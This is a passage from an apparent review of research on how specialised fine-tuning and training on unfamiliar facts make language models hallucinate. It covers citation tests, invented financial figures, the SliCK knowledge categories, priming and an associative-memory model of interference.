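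Abu Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the scientific models are less reliable on every type of hallucination and in every field. Citation scores fell in all seven pairs, which supports this conclusion, but the evidence on unverifiable claims is mixed. OpenFActScore fell in five pairs and barely changed in the two SciTulu pairs. On VeriScore, SciLitLLM1.5-7B dropped from 0.594 to 0.549 and SciTulu-70b barely changed, while OpenScholar rose from 0.604 to 0.629. The researchers attribute this rise to OpenScholar's design, in which the model retrieves papers before answering, but they also describe the task as closed-book, so it is unclear how much retrieval contributed.

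Shorter answers may explain some of the losses. The two SciLitLLM models wrote paragraphs 17% to 23% shorter than their base models, and both programs penalise answers with few claims. But the S1-Base models wrote slightly more than their base models, and their OpenFActScore results still fell by 0.05 to 0.07.

A larger worry is whether the programs can recognise false scientific claims. Ten volunteers with degrees in the relevant fields checked 958 claims by two of the general-purpose models. OpenFActScore matched their verdicts 61% of the time, which was barely better than chance once the researchers allowed for how common each verdict was. VeriScore matched them 69% of the time, although the volunteers had seen the web extracts it relied on. For the humanities, it used Facebook more than any other site. The volunteers agreed with each other on only 72% of claims. The citation check was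 much more dependable, matching a manual check of 115 references 90% of the time. But it tests only whether a work exists, and ten of the 35 genuine references had nothing to do with the concept.

### Missing references and invented ones

Citation scores fell across three small relatives of Llama 2. Meta's own chat version, Llama-2-7b-chat, scored 0.173, the separately instruction-tuned Tulu-2-7b scored 0.059, and SciTulu-7b, which is Tulu-2-7b with further scientific training, scored 0.013. SciTulu-7b's score is so low mainly because it gave so few references. It listed only 0.2 per concept, compared with 1.1 for Tulu-2-7b and 6.6 for Llama-2-7b-chat, so the falling scores do not seem to show a steady increase in fabrication. Tulu-2-7b gave no usable response to 1,223 of the 2,500 citation requests. Both Tulu models also tended to copy the two sample references in the prompt, and these copies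 were not counted.

Scores for the 70-billion-parameter versions did not fall at every step either. Tulu-2 scored 0.300, higher than Llama-2-chat's 0.227. Scientific training then lowered the score to 0.177 and the number of references from 5.1 to 2.1.

Other pairs offer better evidence of invented references. SciLitLLM1.5-14B listed about as many references as its base (5.5 against 5.7) but still scored lower. S1-Base-32B failed to respond to 304 citation requests, while its base failed on 3. Even if S1-Base-32B would have matched its base's average score on those requests, the missing responses would account for only about a third of its decline.

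### Assertive wording and internal doubt

Abu Ahmad and colleagues also report that specialised models are "internally less confident yet linguistically more assertive". They suggest that the models pick up the firm tone of scientific papers without the knowledge behind it. If so, the wording would mislead readers by sounding most certain when the model was least confident.

The pattern holds for the specialised models as a group, but the differences are small. The median token probability was about 86% for the scientific models and 88% for the general ones, and the median certainty of wording was 4.87 for the scientific models and 4.84 for the general ones. The general group included the two Llama-2-chat models, which had very high token probabilities and were not the direct base of any scientific model in the study. Leaving them out reduces the gap in average log probability by more than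 half.

Of the seven pairs, only those of SciTulu-7b and S1-Base-8B clearly showed a drop in internal confidence together with more assertive wording. In SciLitLLM1.5-7B, internal confidence fell and the wording also became less assertive. Internal confidence fell in all four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and rose in all three larger ones. Model size may explain this difference, but seven pairs are too few to establish that.

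Token probability is also a loose measure of a model's confidence in the content of a long paragraph. A model can have high confidence in a fact and still spread its probability over many ways of phrasing it, so a change in style could lower token probability without reducing the model's confidence in the content. Certainty of wording did not correlate with any of the other measures, including the share of claims that the programs could support.

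### What the pairs leave open

Comparing a model with its own base removes the largest confounder, differences in starting knowledge, but it does not isolate scientific content or the amount of training as the cause. SciTulu was trained on about 70,000 scientific instructions mixed with general ones. SciLitLLM was first given further pre-training on billions of tokens of textbooks and journals, then trained on more than three million instructions. The S1-Base models were trained on 170 million papers. Nobody gave the same bases an equal amount of non-scientific training, or stopped the scientific training early to see whether less of it did less harm. Training on facts they did not know may also have harmed some of the models.

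The tests also cover only science, so they cannot show whether SciTulu became worse at history or sport. The citation task comes closest to measuring spillover, because it requires recalling references from memory, which is different from learning to work with a supplied paper.

### Invented figures in financial summaries

Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, had more control over the training because they did it themselves. They fine-tuned one version of Mistral-7B-Instruct on 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing, including summaries and lists of key points, and another on the same examples plus 500 questions about finance and 2,000 calculation exercises. Each model then summarised 240 short texts, 80 of them from real annual reports. Half of the texts contained no absolute amounts, so a faithful summary of those could not contain any either.

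They sorted false claims about quantities by how easy they are to detect. The easiest to detect is an amount with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion", that the text does not support. A bare number, such as "3.3 billion", is harder to detect, and the hardest is an unsupported claim without a figure, such as a statement that debt remained stable.

| Training | Examples | Overt | Bare number | Implied claim |
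|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.4% | 3.3% | 17.9% |
| Financial writing | 1,000 | 82.5% | 34.6% | 3.8% |
| Financial writing, larger set | 3,500 | 64.6% | 16.2% | 9.6% |
| Writing, questions and calculations | 3,500 | 90.8% | 45.8% | 13.3% |

The abstract gives 98% for the last model's overt errors, but the detailed results give 90.8%. The last column is unreliable because, as Li and Liu found, most of the base model's apparent errors there were fair paraphrases, such as "remained stable", that their program had misread. Most of the overt errors counted against it were real figures copied from annual reports. On texts without amounts, the base model invented an amount less than 1% of the time, while the two main fine-tuned versions did so at least 90% of the time.

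One text said that a company's data-centre revenue had risen by 142% and explained why, but gave no other figures. The base model repeated this correctly. The version trained on financial writing reported revenue of 1.3 billion dollars, growth of 13% and an operating cash flow of 1,038 million dollars, none of which was in the text. Some figures also recurred across unrelated summaries. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of that version's outputs, and "USD 1011 million" in half of those from the version with calculations. The models had apparently learned that a financial summary contains revenue, growth and cash flow, and they filled in recurring values even when the text gave none.

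Narrow, uniform examples are a more likely cause of this than poor arithmetic or long training, neither of which explains it. A separate version trained only on calculations got within 1% of the right answer on 32% of test problems, compared with none for the base model. The version trained on 1,000 examples saw each one once, in batches of 16, for only about 60 updates.

The model trained with calculation exercises invented more amounts than one trained on a smaller set of financial writing, an increase of 8 points. Li and Liu argue that the exercises were harmful based on a 26-point increase over a model trained on an equal volume of financial writing. That comparison overstates the effect because the writing-only model often repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, which left little room for invented amounts.

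This is strong evidence that a small amount of fine-tuning can make a model fabricate, but the model was trained to summarise, so the damage was to one of its target tasks. The same training improved other target tasks. On a five-point scale, automatic scores for extracting key points rose from 3.8 to 4.9, while those for summaries fell from 4.7 to 1.6.

### Fluent answers about an unfamiliar product

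In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) examined whether a specialised model had learned its subject or only how to talk about it. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on questions and answers about Lamini, a software library that was probably too new to appear in its pre-training data. On test questions that closely resembled the training ones, the model answered about 80% correctly, though nearly half of those correct answers added details missing from the reference answers. Its answers were almost twice as long as the reference answers.

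They then tested it on 39 function names from the library. The purpose of 23 was easy to guess from the name, as with "add_data", and the other 16 were more obscure. Only functions that passed one stage went on to the next.

| Stage | Guessable names (23) | Obscure names (16) |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the function | 20 | 3 |
| Name the function, given a description of the task | 9 | 0 |
| Pick the right name from similar ones | 1 | 0 |
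| Explain how it resembles another company's function | 0 | 0 |

In the third stage, the model chose between the real name and four invented alternatives. Random guessing would have got about two of the nine right, and the model got one. Its good descriptions therefore seem to have come from reading the names rather than from knowing the library.

The fine-tuned model could also be confidently wrong about the product. When asked whether Lamini could process audio and video, it said yes and described how, although according to the reference answer this would probably need other software. But Porwal and colleagues did not put the same questions to the original Llama model, which might have invented answers just as often. Their experiment shows that fine-tuning failed to teach the new material, but not whether it made the model more likely to invent answers.

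### Medical models, worse and better

Medicine has more specialised models than most fields, but many comparisons do not test them against the models they were fine-tuned from. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) compared seven general models with four medical ones. It found that 76.6% of the general models' answers were free of hallucination, against 51.3% for the medical models. The general group included much newer systems, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of medical training.

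Hallucination rates in *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) show how much the base model can matter. On medical questions, the rate was 57% for PMC-LLaMA, 56% for Meditron and 45% for BioMistral, compared with 21% for the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The medical models were built on the original Llama, Llama 2 and Mistral respectively, so those with older bases hallucinated more. Any of them could have hallucinated less than its own base and still far more than Llama 3.1.

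Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) report in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* that Google's MedGemma did better than Gemma-3, the general model it is based on, in every category of medical hallucination they tested. Specialised training can also help when the model has a document to work from. In *Fine-tuning and structured prompting strategies for question answering over full-text biomedical research*, fine-tuning tended to make answers drawn from full research articles more precise, with larger gains for GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama than for an 8-billion-parameter one.

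Li and Liu's models also had a document to work from, but did not use it. The difference may come from the training examples. Training a model to find answers in an article rewards it for using the article, whereas training it on a thousand similar financial summaries can teach it what a summary usually contains.

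## Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Some of specialised models' errors may come from training on facts they did not learn in pre-training. To test this, researchers must sort the training examples by whether the model had already learned the facts in them. They have mostly done so with short factual questions, because a program can easily check the answers.

### Sorting questions by what a model knows

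In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) introduced SliCK, a sorting method that several later studies use. They put each question to the model in ten prompts, each beginning with four solved questions of the same kind. For every prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled answers, giving 170 answers per question. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

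| Category | Most probable answer correct | Sampled answers | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | In all ten prompts | Any result | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | In some prompts | Any result | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | In none | At least one correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
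| Unknown | In none | None correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

Exact matching makes the test a little too strict. Gekhman and colleagues examined 100 rejected answers and found that ten were paraphrases or gave the answer at a different level of detail. But the Unknown label seems reliable, because the model got at most 3.2% of Unknown test questions right after fine-tuning on other questions.

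### The effect of learning unknown facts

The experiment used Google's PaLM 2-M and questions from EntityQuestions, a collection built from the public database Wikidata. The questions covered 12 relations, such as where a place is or whom a person married. Every training set had 6,142 questions, but the share of Unknown questions ranged from 0% to 100%. The researchers measured accuracy when it peaked on a separate set of questions, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the training data, and again after 50 passes, when the model reproduced every training answer.

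No test question shared a subject or an answer with the training questions, so the models could not have learned the answers from fine-tuning. If one fine-tuned model scored lower than another, it was almost certainly failing on questions that it could answer before fine-tuning.

Accuracy fell as the share of Unknown questions rose. This might have happened only because there were fewer useful examples, so Gekhman and colleagues also trained models on the same sets with the Unknown questions removed. At the point in training when accuracy peaked, removing them made almost no difference. After 50 passes through the training data, the models trained with Unknown questions were clearly less accurate than those trained without them, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown questions.

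The delay occurred because the model learned Unknown examples much more slowly. At its peak it had learned most of the known examples and only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. Accuracy then declined as it learned the rest. A simple equation fitted to all the runs explains 86% of the variation in accuracy:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here *k* is the number of Known examples the model has learned so far, divided by the size of the training set, and *u* is the same fraction for Unknown examples. If half the set is Unknown, learning that half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. Measured accuracy for such a set fell by the same amount, from 43.0% to 38.8%, but this run was one of those used to fit the equation.

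The harm also extended to relations that were absent from the training data. Gekhman and colleagues tested seven of these, after excluding five others that resembled the training relations too closely. The pattern was similar but weaker, with losses of up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the relations in the training data. Learning where unfamiliar places are can therefore make a model more likely to get the founder of a company wrong. However, this spillover was between similar tasks, since all the questions were one-line queries from the same collection.

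### The value of partly known facts

Gekhman and colleagues trained on one category of facts at a time, and MaybeKnown facts gave the best result. HighlyKnown facts did less well, although they would seem the safest choice if Unknown examples do harm. Each cell below shows peak accuracy, then accuracy after 50 passes.

| Training examples | All test questions | HighlyKnown questions | MaybeKnown questions |
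|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% | 60.1% → 58.8% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% | 69.9% → 68.2% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% → 35.4% | 95.0% → 73.5% | 59.2% → 55.8% |
| Unknown | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% | 52.9% → 36.6% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% → 41.8% | 98.0% → 95.5% | 67.6% → 61.7% |

The advantage of MaybeKnown examples came mainly from MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy was almost ten points higher than after training on HighlyKnown examples. Accuracy on the facts the model knew best was almost the same after either kind of training. Training on facts that the model recalls unreliably seems to help it recall other such facts.

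In the row for Unknown examples, the model failed after 50 passes on more than 40% of the questions it had answered correctly in every prompt before fine-tuning. Nobody would normally train on such a set, however, and the model trained on the natural mixture, in which over a third of the questions were Unknown, lost only 1.7 points over the same period.

### A control with only known facts

Gekhman and colleagues tested a single model. Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 on three models: Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their training set combined 8,000 HighlyKnown questions with 8,000 Unknown ones, and their main test used other HighlyKnown questions about the same four relations.

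The smallest model learned the question format in the first one or two passes, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. As it started to learn the Unknown facts, accuracy fell by about 15 points, and the fall stopped once it had learned nearly all of them. The control run, which left out the Unknown questions, showed no such fall. The two larger models ended at about 85% after training on both known and Unknown facts, and at 95–97% after training on known facts only.

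Long training alone did not cause the errors in this setting. The control run had fewer examples, and so presumably fewer updates per pass, but this is unlikely to explain its stability. Gekhman and colleagues kept their training sets the same size, and after training on MaybeKnown facts, accuracy fell by only 0.4 points between its peak and the fiftieth pass. Longer training did harm when it gave the model time to learn unknown facts, so stopping early can limit the damage.

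Kaplan and colleagues attribute the loss to interference between new facts and similar stored ones. Accuracy fell more on facts that the model knew less well. In the smallest model, accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell from about 64% to 43% after mixed training, but only to about 60% after training on known facts. WeaklyKnown facts, by contrast, suffered more from training on HighlyKnown facts alone. The model got about 15–17% of them right at the start and about 14% after mixed training, but only 4–5% after training on HighlyKnown facts, so training on well-known facts can also damage some of what the model knows.

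The amount of fine-tuning data may matter too. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, fine-tuned five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models to answer factual questions from memory. Models trained on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse than those trained on 240. Results also varied by over 12% depending on how well the model already knew the training facts, which agrees with the other experiments.

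### Longer answers and real instructions

Developers seldom fine-tune an assistant on one-line questions, so in *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in answers from OpenAssistant, a crowd-sourced collection of conversations. They split each answer into single claims and asked the pre-trained model, Qwen3-4B-Base, five questions about each factual claim, with two attempts per question. A claim counted as known if at least two of the questions produced a supporting answer and no more than two produced a contradicting one. By this test, the model did not know 21% of the factual claims.

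They then built three training sets in which all, half or none of the factual claims were known. Each set used the same prompts and contained 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The table shows the results for biographies of 500 people written by the trained models. The numbers of unsupported claims are calculated from the published figures.

| Known claims in training | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
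|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | about 2,500 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | about 6,500 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | about 5,700 | 39.1% |

Training on known claims more than halved the number of unsupported claims, but largely because the model refused to write 214 of the biographies. It also made far fewer supported claims, so it is better described as more cautious than as remembering more.

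The pattern also differs from the linear one that Gekhman and colleagues found, since replacing the remaining known claims with unknown ones made almost no difference to the share supported. A test on 500 more varied subjects gave a similar result, with 84.7%, 78.7% and 79.0% of claims supported. Becker and colleagues could not hold everything constant, as the training answers averaged 16.5 claims when all the factual ones were known and 12.6 when none were.

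### Damage across types of fact

With real facts, researchers can only estimate what a model learned in pre-training. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, avoided this problem by creating Biography-Reasoning, a data set of 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the biographies of 2,000 people, and later used half of these people as known facts for fine-tuning and half for testing. They left out the biographies of the remaining 1,000, who supplied the unknown facts.

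Dang and colleagues trained the baseline model on questions about all four types of fact, using only known people. For each of four other models, they replaced all the questions of one type with questions about unknown people. They tested every model on the invented people and on 1,000 real questions from EntityQuestions, which they call the Wiki test set.

| Type with unknown people | Birth year | Death year | Subject | University | Real questions |
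|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 54.9% | 65.0% | 51.9% | 44.2% | 19.9% |
| Birth year | 25.2% | 61.8% | 51.3% | 43.0% | 17.9% |
| Death year | 52.1% | 32.2% | 51.1% | 42.6% | 16.8% |
| Subject | 53.9% | 62.7% | 24.4% | 44.5% | 16.5% |
| University | 52.8% | 63.5% | 50.8% | 17.9% | 14.3% |

Accuracy on the replaced type fell by half or more. It fell by about 1.5 points on average on the other invented types, and by 3.5 points on the real questions. A difference of one or two points on a test of this size could be chance, but accuracy on the real questions fell in all four models. Accuracy on the other invented types probably fell less because the training data still included known examples of them.

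Even the baseline answered only a fifth of the real questions, although Dang and colleagues had selected ones that the model could answer at least some of the time. The baseline had apparently lost access to much of this knowledge already. The preparatory training may be partly responsible, since its 2,000 invented biographies also contained many new facts.

They also varied the share of unknown people within one type from 5% to 100%. When they kept the remaining known examples, accuracy fell gradually at first, then sharply once unknown people dominated. When they removed the known examples, accuracy collapsed even with few unknown ones. A few unknown facts could therefore do more harm as the only examples of their type than when mixed with known ones.

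The likely reason is that known examples reward the model for using the name in the question. If the model has already learned where a person studied, attending to the name leads to the right answer. When every person is unknown, the name does not help at first, and the model can reduce its training loss only by learning which answers usually follow that kind of question or by slowly memorising each person's answer. Dang and colleagues found that the model's attention to the name dropped as accuracy did, which fits this explanation. However, removing the known examples also left the model with less training on that type of question, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

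The same pattern appeared when the training facts were real. Relative to baseline, accuracy fell by 37% on the replaced type, 3% on the other types and 7% on the wider set of real questions. The pattern also appeared in three other models. In the largest of these, Qwen2.5-32B, the corresponding losses were 74%, 3% and 10%.

Stopping early may offer less protection when a whole type of fact is new to the model. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on the replaced type halved after a single pass, and training for 20 passes made it no worse. This seems to conflict with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that unknown facts do little harm until the model has learned them. But they mostly used mixed sets, and their model trained only on Unknown facts was already six points behind the one trained on the natural mixture at its peak.

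### Imitating the answers to unfamiliar examples

These experiments mostly concern facts that the model knew before fine-tuning. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied how a model responds to a question it cannot answer. They propose that it gives the kind of answer that unfamiliar examples had in training.

Their argument starts from the training loss. A model that cannot work out the answers to unfamiliar examples can still lower its loss by making the same well-chosen guess for all of them. They define this "blind guess" as

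$$P_{\text{unf}}(y) = \arg\min_{P(y)} \sum_{(x_i,\,s_i)\,\in\,D_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}\bigl(P(y),\, s_i\bigr)$$

where *D*_unf is the set of unfamiliar examples, *s*ᵢ is the training answer or reward for question *x*ᵢ, and *L* is the loss. The guess *P*(*y*) does not depend on the question. In supervised fine-tuning, the best guess simply matches how often each answer occurs among the unfamiliar examples. If half of those answers are B and half are C, guessing B and C with equal probability gives an average loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Spreading the guess evenly over A, B, C and D gives 1.39.

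Kang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on two multiple-choice training sets. In one, the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In the other, the answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over all four letters, while the second model's approached an even split between B and C.

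They then used trivia questions and replaced the answers to unfamiliar training examples with "I don't know". The resulting model gave this reply more often as test questions became less familiar. A control model was trained with the same number of these replies assigned to random questions, and its refusals did not depend on familiarity. When the model refused therefore depended on which training questions were paired with refusals, not on how many were. This may also explain why Becker and colleagues' model refused so often after training on known claims, even though all three training sets contained the same number of refusals.

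Gekhman and colleagues tried the same replacement on a training set that was half Unknown. At the peak, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Wrong answers fell from 57% of all test questions to 22%, while correct answers fell from 43% to 36%. Accuracy on the questions it answered was still 61.8% after 50 passes. Training on unfamiliar questions is therefore much less harmful than training on unfamiliar answers.

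The same tendency appeared in reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also lost 3 points, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining carried no penalty, a guess was worthwhile only if it had more than a 60% chance of being right, and the model increasingly abstained. Training can therefore produce the strategy that the exam argument predicts. But all these tests used questions from the same collections as the training data, so they are better evidence of what a model says when it lacks an answer than of whether training raises errors in distant subjects.

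### New facts in unrelated contexts

A newly learned fact can also turn up as a wrong answer to another question. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, call this priming. They generated 1,320 short texts, ranging from plain truths to nonsense, each built around one of 12 keywords for colours, places, jobs or foods. They added each text to a separate training run, usually in 20 to 40 consecutive batches of eight examples.

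One text about hurricanes ended by associating joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, the model also used the word to describe human skin, sand and polluted water. It described polluted water as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion".

Sun and colleagues measured priming as the keyword's probability after training divided by its probability before, averaged over prompts on the same theme. A rise from 0.01% to 1% gives a score of 100, even though the model would still rarely produce the word. The score is therefore a better measure of how far a new fact has spread than of how many errors it causes.

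The best predictor of priming was how unexpected the keyword was in its text. Priming usually followed if the model had given the keyword a probability below about one in a thousand before training, and there was very little priming above that level. The relationship held for versions of PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama, and it appeared after the model had seen a text just three times, 20 batches apart. So a new fact can affect other answers well before 50 passes through the data.

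Sun and colleagues tested whether surprise was a cause of priming by rewriting the 48 texts that had primed the model most, adding intermediate steps that made the keyword less surprising. This cut the median priming score by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, while the models still learned the original texts. The researchers could not explain why surprising texts caused more priming. In PaLM 2, priming increased as the model memorised a text, but in Gemma and Llama priming and memorisation were not linked.

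Priming was much weaker across themes than within them. A text about a colour affected answers about other colours far more than answers about countries or jobs. Similarly, in Dang and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on unknown birth years did the most damage to answers about other birth years.

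## How learning one thing changes answers to another

Researchers disagree about why learning new facts makes a model give wrong answers about other facts, especially similar ones. Their explanations predict different patterns of errors, so experiments can help decide between them.

### Three explanations for lost facts

One explanation is that fine-tuning teaches a habit of answering, because every training example ends with an answer even when the model doesn't know the fact. Kang and colleagues found such habits, including in reward models. When all the unfamiliar answers in a reward model's training data were correct, it learned to rate unfamiliar wrong answers as correct. If a habit like this also makes a model lose facts it already knew, training on different sets of unknown facts should do about the same amount of harm.

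Another explanation is that the model runs out of room to store facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on invented biographies and calculated the minimum number of bits needed to store what each had learned. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range across studies at 2 to 4 bits. In a model near its limit, new facts would displace old ones. The damage should then spread across all the facts the model has stored and grow with the number of new ones.

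The remaining explanation is interference, in which changing parameters to store one fact also alters the model's answers about similar facts that depend on those parameters. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) proposed a related idea for knowledge editing, which changes chosen facts in a trained model. In its account, a model represents related entities in an orderly geometric structure, and an edit distorts that structure. If interference is the cause, errors should increase mainly for entities that resemble the new ones.

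### The invented-names test

Kaplan and colleagues tested these predictions by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5-1.5B on invented answers to one question, "Which country is X located in?" Depending on the run, X was either a name-like string made from pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena" (Bergamo and Pasadena), or a random identifier, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They paired every string with a real country and trained on between 1,000 and a million of these facts, keeping the settings the same. They then tested the model on real places that it had known well before fine-tuning.

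The model learned all the new facts in every run. A million name-like strings lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points from its peak, whereas random identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points, however many there were. (Training on 8,000 real but unknown facts had cost the same model about 15 points.)

The kind of answer made little difference when Kaplan and colleagues repeated the million-fact runs with invented country names and with random labels in place of real countries. Runs with name-like places lost between 38 and 41 points with each kind of answer, and runs with random identifiers lost about 4.

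These results count against a general habit of answering, because both kinds of string gave the model the same practice at answering questions about unknown places. They don't rule out a narrower habit, because every identifier began with "Loc_" and the model may have learned to treat such strings separately from real place names. They also don't contradict Kang and colleagues' findings, which mostly concern questions that a model could not answer in the first place.

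A rough calculation counts against the capacity explanation. Allen-Zhu and Li give a formula for the number of bits in a set of facts. For one fact per name, and leaving out a small term for the list of possible answers, it is

$$\text{bits} \approx N\left(\log_2\frac{N_0}{N} + \log_2 D\right)$$

where *N* is the number of facts, *N*₀ the number of possible names and *D* the number of possible answers. There are about 4.3 billion identifiers with eight hexadecimal digits. With a million facts and about 200 countries, each fact takes roughly 12 bits for the name and 8 for the country, or 20 million bits in total. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1.5 billion parameters can hold 3 billion bits, so the new facts would need less than 1% of its capacity. Pre-training might already have filled the model, but displacing 1% of its knowledge would not cost 39 points. Nor does a lack of room explain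 why identifiers do so much less harm than names.

### More overlap, more forgetting

Names and identifiers differ greatly, so Kaplan and colleagues also made two intermediate kinds of string by replacing one or two pieces of each name with pieces of random identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they used cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles) to measure how closely the model's internal representations of each kind resembled those of real cities. They also trained a simple classifier to recognise cities from the model's activations. Then they fine-tuned the model on 10,000 facts of each kind.

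| New names | Similarity to real cities | Classifier's probability of "city" | Loss of accuracy on real places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like strings | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The loss rises steadily with similarity. The similarity measure gave the same order in nearly every layer of the model, but the classifier was unreliable in the middle layers and didn't separate the four kinds in one of two smaller repeats.

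Kaplan and colleagues call this semantic overlap, though the invented name Bergadena has no meaning beyond its resemblance to real names. The invented names share pieces of words with real ones, along with whatever the model associates with those pieces.

Fine-tuning also changed how the model represented real places. Kaplan and colleagues measured this drift as 1 minus the cosine similarity between a place's representation before and during training, at the middle layer. Drift rose to about 5% in the first pass through the data with both name-like strings and identifiers, apparently because the model was learning the question format. It then stayed near 5% with identifiers but rose to about 11% with name-like strings. When the researchers used self-distillation with name-like strings, drift stayed near 5%. This method keeps the model's outputs close to those of an earlier copy, and it prevented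 most of the forgetting.

During ordinary training, the similarity between the real places and the invented ones fell by about 0.09 on average, and the real places also shifted relative to one another. The new names seem to have displaced the old ones rather than merged with them.

### An associative-memory model

Kaplan and colleagues explain why overlap should matter with a simplified model of how facts are stored. Each subject *x*, such as Milan, has a vector *k*ₓ called its key. Each possible answer *y*, such as Italy, has a vector *u*ᵧ. The memory is a matrix *W* that adds up one product for every stored fact:

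$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\,k_x^{\top}$$

Here *f(x)* is the stored answer for *x*. To answer a question about *x*, the model gives each candidate *y* the score

$$s_y(x) = u_y^{\top} W k_x = \sum_{x'} (u_y \cdot u_{f(x')})\,(k_{x'} \cdot k_x)$$

and picks the highest. If all the keys are at right angles to one another, every term except the one for *x* itself is zero, and each fact is independent of the rest. If two keys overlap, part of one subject's answer leaks into the other's scores.

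Now suppose training adds a new subject with answer *a*. The model currently gives each answer *y* the probability *p*ᵧ for that subject. With the usual training loss, the slope of the loss with respect to the score *s*ᵧ is *p*ᵧ − 1 for the correct answer and *p*ᵧ for every other answer. One training step therefore raises the correct answer's score and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities. For the memory as a whole, the change is

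$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_a - \bar u)\,k_{\text{new}}^{\top}, \qquad \bar u = \sum_y p_y u_y$$

where η is the learning rate. To find the effect on an old subject, multiply this change by the old subject's key:

$$\Delta s_y(\text{old}) = \eta\,\bigl(u_y \cdot (u_a - \bar u)\bigr)\times\bigl(k_{\text{new}} \cdot k_{\text{old}}\bigr)$$

The first bracket depends on the answers and sets the size of the push. The second bracket is the overlap between the two keys and determines how much of that push reaches the old fact.

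Suppose the new fact is that Bergadena is in Greece, and the model initially gives Greece a probability of 20% and Italy 40%. Let η be 1, and let the answer vectors be at right angles and have length 1. For Bergadena, the step raises Greece's score by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and lowers Italy's by 0.4. For Milan, the same scores change by these amounts multiplied by Milan's overlap with Bergadena. The table uses overlaps close to the average similarities that Kaplan and colleagues measured, and assumes the same starting probabilities for the identifier.

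| Effect on Milan of learning that… | Key overlap | Score for Greece | Score for Italy | Italy's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergadena is in Greece | 0.70 | +0.56 | −0.28 | −0.84 |
| Loc_fcfb46ee is in Greece | 0.45 | +0.36 | −0.18 | −0.54 |
| A place with no overlap is in Greece | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Italy originally led Greece by 1.5 in the model's scores for Milan, two pushes like the one from Bergadena would make the model place Milan in Greece, but two pushes from identifiers would not.

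With many new facts, the pushes point in different directions and partly cancel. Treating what remains as random noise, Kaplan and colleagues estimate the chance of forgetting an old fact as

$$P(\text{forget}) \approx g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right), \qquad S = \sum_j (k_j \cdot k_{\text{old}})^2$$

where *m* is the correct answer's lead before fine-tuning, *d* is the number of dimensions of the vectors, and *g* is a function that falls as its argument rises. *S* adds up the squared overlaps with all the new subjects, so forgetting should increase with both the number of new facts and their similarity to old ones. It should also be worse for facts with a small lead, which fits the larger losses on facts that the model knew only in some wordings.

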